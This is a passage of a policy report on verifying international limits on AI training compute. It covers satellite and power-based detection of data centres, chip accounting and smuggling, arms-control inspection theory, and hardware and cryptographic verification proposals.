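Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its staff usually start from a news report, a company announcement or a permit, then look for the site in satellite images. When the press reported new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

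The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of how much power the computers use:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. They calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Other estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause much larger errors. The researchers at first estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin needed 1,500 MW, because they had taken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

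Satellites are especially good for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so a rival could notice a large new one well before anyone trained a model there, rather than discovering a forbidden run only after the model exists.

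Some very large sites lack an external cooling plant, the most recognisable feature of a data centre. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, the second-largest known AI data centre by power at 1,037 MW, has none because it cools its chips directly with air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The researchers expect this design to become less practical as developers pack more power into each building. They also had regulatory filings and other reports about the site, which a secret site would not provide.

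### Why 10 megawatts matters

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate depends mainly on cooling. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Rare on buildings this small: 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
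| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The direct evidence comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten, the true miss rate for such sites could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level; if there were fifty, it could be as high as 6%. Four small sites are also too few to establish where detection fails, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the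 time.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on this single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect.

Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a whole country for unknown ones. If a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. The Federation of American Scientists report is more doubtful about such searches than Koopmanschap and Barten are. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too ordinary to find without some idea of where they are. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. The smallest unreported site that researchers can realistically find from public sources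 may therefore be closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW.

Even the higher figure would be good enough for the loosest treaty limit described earlier, 10^27 FLOP, because breaking it in 90 days takes about 320 MW. But breaking a limit of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes only 3.2 MW, the same as the largest site that Clymer's program missed. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it takes 0.32 MW, and satellites would be of little use.

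These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment would weaken every method, so nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. But they consider the larger size difficult to hide and the whole question under-researched.

### Electricity and heat

AI data centres use almost as much electricity at night as during the day, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. An electricity company could look for this pattern in its records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. These are few enough to check one by one, although the estimate probably misses some Chinese and company-owned sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions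 of ordinary commercial customers use about that much.

Refrigeration, telephone exchanges and some factories can also produce a steady load. US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each. These would look much like large AI data centres in the records.

Getting the records is harder for a rival, since electricity companies have no reason to share them with a foreign government. But some information becomes public. In Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility published the location and capacity of two substations supplying xAI's Colossus data centre. The Federation of American Scientists report used these details to estimate that a third substation of similar size could supply about 150 MW, which agreed with what the utility later announced.

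Satellites can measure a building's heat without its owner's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes over the day, because their chips run and need cooling around the clock. Commercial satellites can now take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one that showed activity at a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The method's main weakness is that thermal images show that machines are running but not what kind they are. The Rockdale site, for example, belonged to a bitcoin mining company.

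### Subtracting the known chips

A rival can try to count AI chips even if it cannot find the data centres that hold them. A few companies sell most of the world's AI chips, and many of them publish their revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales of Nvidia and AMD chips by dividing revenue by average prices. AMD, for example, earned about $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If it had sold only its MI300X chip, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, it would have sold between about 333,000 and 500,000 chips. The real calculation also has to estimate how many of each model AMD sold.

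Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's totals to estimate how many chips might be hidden. Their "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's usual unit:

20.2 million produced − 15.7 million traced to an owning company = 4.5 million

Of the remaining chips, 1.12 million fall under a general category for China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

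A million H100s running at 40% utilisation would reach 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the loosest limit in the treaty proposals. The bound therefore does not rule out a breach of any of the proposed limits. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, those chips could form about 310 clusters, each able to break the limit in 90 days.

The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller than a million chips, because the untraced chips likely belong to many different owners. But it could also be larger, because a government could build a secret cluster from chips whose owner is known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates which company owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them.

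Far fewer chips had a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world's total. This share appears to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 American sites at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million then delivered. Of the 15.7 million chips with a known owner, about 13 million therefore had no known location.

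Coverage has improved considerably since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026 and at 46% by 3 December, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database now covers 99 sites, and Epoch AI estimates that the five largest contain almost 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as all 13 sites did a year earlier. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation that a more thorough search would find more. Many of the missing chips may be in data centres that are not hidden, since Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

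Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish a lot. But the method can also work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images and company statements.

Smuggling makes the accounts less reliable for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate draws on reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain and evidence of their resale in China. The ownership figures leave the smuggled chips out of China's total, so they presumably appear under other owners. Adding them to the 1.12 million already attributed to China gives between 1.4 and 2.7 million.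 Another possible sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The subtraction also magnifies errors. If the production total is wrong by 5%, the remainder changes by about a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be missing. Errors of this size are plausible. You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed between 2 and 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and the difference between those two figures is equivalent to about 670,000 H100s. For Huawei's 2025 output, they prefer a figure of about 800,000 chips to the US Commerce Department's 200,000, which may include only chips made entirely in China.

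In Amazon's case the calculation is partly circular. You et al. begin with two large data centres that Epoch AI has already studied and estimate what share of Amazon's chips they contain. If Amazon had a large site that nobody knew about, its chips could be missing from both the production total and the list of known locations, so subtracting one from the other would not reveal them.

The figure of 20.2 million is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If 5% of chips remain unaccounted for while the total doubles, the possible hidden cluster doubles too. Koopmanschap and Barten count only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

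A working agreement could improve on these public estimates by using chip makers' delivery records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips hidden before the agreement began.

### People and paperwork

A large data centre needs builders, engineers, suppliers and usually official permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so public statements and private records from the suppliers of these components could help reveal a hidden site. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which can give their number and size.

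Documents and images are more useful together. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. Photographs from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Outsiders could recognise the breach because they knew the permitted number and could count the turbines. But they were free to fly over the site and complain about what they found, which a foreign government might not allow. If an agreement relied on such public evidence, Beijing would learn more about American compliance than Washington would about China's.

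Smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention. With ten insiders instead of the 50 in the earlier whistleblower example, the monthly chance of exposure falls from about 9.5% to 2%, which is too low to deter cheating in the basic repeated game.

### Finding a site and knowing its purpose

A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a missile silo, but its purpose is as hard to judge as that of a biological laboratory. The Cold War cases described earlier make the comparison clearer:

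| Facility | Can satellites find it? | What its appearance leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Usually, during construction | How many warheads its missile carries |
| Large data centre | Usually, during construction | Which chips are inside, who uses them and for what |
| Small cluster in an ordinary building | Rarely | Whether it contains any AI chips at all |
| Biological weapons laboratory | The building, but it can look like a vaccine factory | Whether it makes weapons or medicines |

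Even silos caused some confusion when the United States mistook Soviet launch-control posts for extra ones. Nuclear weapons plants are harder to interpret. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that no automatic method can determine from images whether a suspected site is making weapons, because the visible signs are subtle, vary between sites and may be disguised.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from others. Even at a known AI site, the amount of compute per megawatt depends on the type of chip. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. A 100 MW building could therefore contain about 48,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents. Images taken before the roof goes on may show the planned rack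 layout, but not which chips the racks will hold.

Outsiders may also not know who is using the chips, because rental arrangements for a site are often secret. Once a data centre is operating, ordinary satellite images show few changes apart from cars coming and going, so they would not reveal a switch from inference to forbidden training.

Remote observation is therefore better suited to checking limits on the size of data centres than limits on training. Suppose a state declares a 100 MW site but builds one of 200 MW. If estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, observers would probably estimate between 143 and 280 MW and see that the site was larger than declared. If the true figure were 120 MW, the estimate would probably fall between 86 and 168 MW, and the state could plausibly deny a breach. Determining whether either site had trained a forbidden model would require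 evidence from the chips themselves or from records of what they ran.

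## Telling permitted from forbidden uses of the same chips

Checking compliance with a limit on training requires evidence from inside the data centre, but its owner has good reason to keep a rival out, because the building may also hold commercial and military secrets. An agreement therefore depends on how much a monitor needs to see and how much harm that access could do.

### Missiles, fermenters and AI clusters

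In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and ask why only some became subject to arms control. They use two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. "Integration" is how widely industry and the armed forces use the technology. Monitors need closer access when uses are hard to distinguish, and that access is more dangerous when integration is high, because an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others.

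| | Narrow range of uses | Wide use in industry or the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible if monitors stay outside or have limited access |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology: agreement very unlikely |

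Technologies can move between these groups. An attempt to freeze American and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached the SALT agreements. Spacecraft moved in the opposite direction once they could dock with satellites, because the same ability could be used for repair or sabotage. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

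Daley uses the fermenter to show why biotechnology is so difficult. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of poor distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The only agreement they find in that zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

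They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because any sign of a military purpose would be deep in the software and AI is spreading through most industries and weapons. Daley is less pessimistic about large clusters of AI chips. He places them between missiles and fermenters because the clusters are physical installations that outsiders can partly observe.

Where clusters belong depends largely on the rule, since they resemble warships under a limit on the size of data centres and fermenters under a limit on training. The forecast for AI is also based on little evidence. Vaynman and Volpe found only five technologies in the dead zone, and they excluded components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons in themselves.

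Engineers could also make permitted uses easier to recognise. One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but would make it inefficient to train one model across many sets. Another proposal is to build chips that can only do inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* notes that companies already sell chips specialised for inference. A determined state might still train models on them, so a treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be unsuitable for training.

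### Enough access to reassure, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but it must not give the monitor so much military advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no agreement is possible.

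In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Monitoring meets the transparency requirement when:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

τ is the monthly chance that the monitor discovers a secret programme, and λ is the monthly chance that the programme succeeds. S is how much better off the two states together are with the agreement than without one. G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were caught. k is the monthly cost of the programme, and δ is again the weight on next month. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

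The table uses the illustrative values δ = 0.95, S = 40, G = 100 and k = 1.

| Average time the secret programme needs | Chance of success per month (λ) | Lowest sufficient chance of discovery per month (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 5% | 5% |
| 10 months | 10% | 14% |
| 3 months | 33% | 71% |

Battleships took years to build, so the naval powers of the 1920s could rely on spies and newspapers to expose cheating. A forbidden training run might take only three months, so monitoring must be much closer, which makes the security requirement harder to meet.

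Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the programmes had ended would also have revealed how to reach him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A government whose intelligence agencies shared a data centre with commercial customers might also obstruct inspectors and arouse the same suspicion.

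The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access to its own factories. The final arrangement gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

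Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be easier when the parties trust a third party to do the monitoring, when sensors work well from a distance, or when both societies are open. But third-party monitoring can be misused, as when the CIA reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. The effect of better sensors is also hard to separate from other causes. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making SALT I possible, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the changing appearance of the missiles. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes or domestic unrest can make agreements possible, and that states that expect deception then choose intensive verification.

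In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase monitoring as far as necessary. The proposals for checking chips are all designed to come close to this kind of monitoring.

### Rerunning a sample of declared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two tasks that a monitor faces at a known data centre. It must check that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and that the chips did nothing else. For the first task, the monitor can have some of the work repeated:

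1. The operator logs every job, including the code, the data and regular snapshots of any model in training.
2. It immediately sends the monitor a "hash" of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so the operator cannot rewrite the record later.
3. The monitor picks some records at random.
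4. The operator brings the original files to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes and repeat the work, for example by training the model from one snapshot to the next.
5. The facility tells the monitor only whether the results match and whether the rules allowed the job.

The monitor learns roughly how many jobs there were and when they ran, but it never sees the code, the data or the model. The operator must be able to trust that the facility leaks nothing, and the monitor must be able to trust that the facility's computers are not producing false results. Repeating the work exactly is also difficult, because AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order and so can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. The parties would have to agree on how large a difference to accept.

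Cooperating organisations have already demonstrated part of this process. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a trial with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models. The approach also lets the monitor keep its tests secret, which matters if a test contains dangerous knowledge or if a developer could train a model to pass it.

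The trial did not involve rival states, and Harack warns against relying on current technology to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. He suggests protecting their secrets in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### Recording what enters and leaves

An operator could falsify its logs before it calculates the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would calculate hashes directly from the data entering and leaving the data centre. Only the hashes would go to the monitor, who could later ask the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility.

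Simple glass splitters would divide the light in the optical cables, so the operator could see everything the gateway sends to the monitor. Because the splitters contain no electronics in which either side could hide something, the two sides would not have to agree on a chip that both trust. They would still have to guard the building to make sure it had no other connection to the outside.

The monitor can check a huge amount of traffic with a modest sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is:

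1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic, but the operator must store all the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

The gateway is better suited to rules on what leaves a data centre than to a training limit. It would make a secretly trained model difficult to send out, but it would not directly reveal the training, and a state could still use the model inside the building. Recording the traffic between chips would provide more direct evidence, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe that method separately.

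In June 2026 the gateway was still a design. Its inventors expect the main cost of a demonstration device to be a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, with relatively little spent on parts. Four engineers working for six months at an illustrative $250,000 a year each would cost $500,000.

### Measuring power

Rerunning declared jobs does not reveal jobs that the operator left out. To find those, the monitor needs an independent measure of what the chips were doing. It can clamp its own meter around a power cable, so it does not have to trust the operator's chips or software.

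During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results. Inference uses power less regularly because customers' requests arrive at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a program that tracks the training cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings a second. Against the most effective concealment they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs over a full day.

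These results come entirely from simulated power data, and the researchers chose the figures for inference themselves. The program also recognizes training only by its rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by only one chip, an Nvidia H200, for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running inference or training a small model. A detector learned from recordings of permitted work alone and raised an alarm at anything else. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It can fail if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or inaccurate.

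At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little evidence to make it reliable. A large training run would trigger thousands of alarms at once, so it might still be easy to recognise. Only a test on many chips could settle this. The model in the experiment was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

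Other tests cover a wider range of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) collected 1,610 recordings from an electrical current probe on a single chip as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Kimpson and colleagues cite 97% accuracy for a probe of this type. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for a method that combines power with network and processor data, but argues that power alone cannot separate AI training from work such as climate simulation. That argument is convincing for slow readings of total power consumption, but the probe results suggest that very fast readings contain more information.

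Even accurate power readings leave some doubt about how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a monitor can reduce this doubt by repeating declared work on its own hardware and measuring how much energy the work needs. Power measurement and sampled reruns are therefore more useful together.

### Signed records and guarantee processors

The chip itself could also provide evidence of how it was used. It would contain a secret key and a security circuit that allowed only approved software to start. As it ran, the chip would record hashes of the code and the model and sign them with the key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that a genuine chip had produced the record, without seeing the computation itself.

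Records from the chips themselves could give the most precise evidence, but the monitor has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the protection of the key. The US government would have to trust records from Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government would have to trust records from Nvidia's. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have similar commercial security features, called confidential computing, but Nvidia did not design them with hostile governments in mind. Chips without adequate security might have to be replaced.

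Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the checking to a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. It could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to connect the chip to a larger cluster than the agreement allowed. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could update the rules.

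Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could come to trust such a device by examining an existing design, developing a new one together, or each supplying a guarantee processor and having the device lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie prefer a joint design for the enclosure because methods for proving that physical protection works are less reliable than methods for checking software. Duplicating the security parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chips, an increase of $15 million for chips worth $300 million.

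The factories would need monitoring as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices and comparing it with the agreed design. The formula for random checks shows how well this would work:

| Compromised devices | Training limit they could break in 90 days | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 10^24 FLOP | 27% |
| 3,200 | 10^25 FLOP | 96% |
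| 320,000 | 10^27 FLOP | Almost 100% |

The sample would work well for the higher limits, but a strict limit would require testing many more devices.

A processor that can block workloads also gives power to whoever controls it. A flaw in its licensing system might let one country restrict another's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

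*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan have designed security components that a FlexHEG might use. But the United States and China have not jointly designed or tested a complete device, so it is unknown whether both would trust one.

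### Checking one cluster

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a state declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Over 90 days the cluster provides 21.6 million chip-hours. The monitor only needs to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, not account for everything the chips did. This method is called compute accounting.

The operator submits this account:

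| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inference | 14.0 |
| Several training runs, the largest at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 2.4 |
| No usable record | 1.2 |
| Total | 21.6 |

The most worrying possibility is that the operator secretly continued the largest run until it passed the limit. This would have taken another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. To be cautious, the monitor assumes that the operator achieved a high utilisation of 60%, which gives:

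7 × 10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.2 million chip-hours

The missing records could account for 1.2 million of these chip-hours. The operator would have to disguise the other 2 million as something else, so the records for about 10% of the 20.4 million logged chip-hours would be false. If each record covers one chip-hour and a check always exposes a false one, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If a record lists a chip as idle, there is nothing to rerun, so the monitor would compare the record with the power readings.

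An honest operator's records will sometimes fail a check too. If 1% do, the operator has a 36% chance of at least one failure in 44 checks. The monitor could tell honest operators from cheats by checking 200 records, since an honest operator should then have about 2 failures and a cheat about 22.

The arithmetic is simple, but some of the steps are much better tested than others:

| Step | What people have demonstrated | What remains conjecture |
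|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Inspectors can do this with existing methods | Whether rivals would admit the inspectors |
| Fix the records with hashes | The cryptography is in everyday use | Whether a gateway could record all of a large data centre's traffic |
| Rerun a sample | Organisations have run agreed programs on each other's private data | Whether rivals could build a facility that both trust |
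| Check for undeclared training with power readings | Tests on single chips and simulated data centres | Whether this works in a real cluster whose operator is a state |
| Release only the verdict | Researchers have reduced leaks in small, well-defined tasks | Whether this would protect secrets from an intelligence agency |

If the limit were lowered to 10^24 FLOP, the same account would be far less reassuring. A run of that size takes only about 463,000 chip-hours at 60% utilisation, or 2% of the total, so two such runs could fit within the missing records alone. The monitor would need almost complete records before sampling could help.

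The account also covers only one cluster. A developer can train a model at several sites, so the parties would have to combine the accounts from all declared sites and search separately for undeclared ones.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Better technology should let a monitor learn more about compliance while intruding less, but Daley argues that it also makes secrets easier to extract from the evidence. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could combine even a small amount of information with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to help estimate when a new model will be ready or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

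Daley fears this will create a vicious circle. A state worried about spying limits what it reveals, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival's domestic critics use that doubt to demand closer inspections, which make the state more worried about spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis can reduce both the access a monitor needs and the access a state can safely give.

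Harack's answer is to control what information the check releases. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can examine a program line by line to make sure it keeps and transmits only what the check requires. For example, a power meter that takes two readings a second produces about five million numbers a month. A sealed device could analyse those readings and send the monitor only a monthly yes or no on whether the cluster had complied.

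Daley accepts that goal and calls it "filterability". Parties would specify in advance what each check can reveal, test what a rival could learn by repeating the check or combining its results with other data, and let the inspected state audit what the monitor kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that they could do the same for large AI clusters against a hostile state. Filters also don't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

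If a check reports only yes or no, a yes is all the monitor needs. After a no, the monitor cannot tell a forbidden training run from a broken sensor, and it will want to see the evidence behind the result. The inspected state must then choose, as before, between exposing secrets and appearing guilty. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what additional information a failed check would release, starting with the least sensitive.

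Daley wants experts from rival countries to test possible checks before their governments settle on negotiating positions, and to measure what the checks detect and what sensitive information they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI is changing too fast for a process that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. The first rounds could use ordinary chips and published models, so no country would have to reveal anything sensitive to take part.

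## Software, efficiency gains and thresholds that go out of date

Governments would adopt a training cap because of what a finished model can do, but the cap limits compute because inspectors can measure it. Software weakens the link between compute and capability. Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can use it without training anything.

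### Files instead of shipments

A government can destroy a missile silo while foreign inspectors watch, but it can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a trained model, because a model is a file that can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. A one-gigabit connection can transfer that in a little over two hours, without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect. Barnett adds that training also creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across chips and save them repeatedly.

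Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a cap failed once, the parties would have to monitor clusters thousands of times smaller than those it was designed for, which satellites cannot find.

The file also doesn't show how its owner intends to use it. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. Such abilities soon spread beyond the companies that develop them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

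### The American control on model weights

The United States tried to regulate model weights in the same way as chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them to its export controls under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that exporters needed a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if its training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken 10^26 operations. BIS believed no existing model had reached that level.

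The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one, since restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download would achieve little. Anyone who published a large enough model could therefore raise the cut-off. If a Chinese company had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported every closed model below that level without a licence. The rule also ranked models by operations alone, so a closed model that was more capable because of better algorithms could have escaped the control.

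Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule removes the control on weights and extends the controls on chips and remote access to them. BIS never enforced the control on weights, so nobody learned whether licensing could have kept the weights in the country.

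### How fast a threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a limit of T must fall to T/g^n after n years to cover the same ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate of g, about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

The table starts with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and shows how many H100s could reach the adjusted limit in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

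| Yearly gain (g) | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 | 3 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 64 | 1 | 1, in just over two days |

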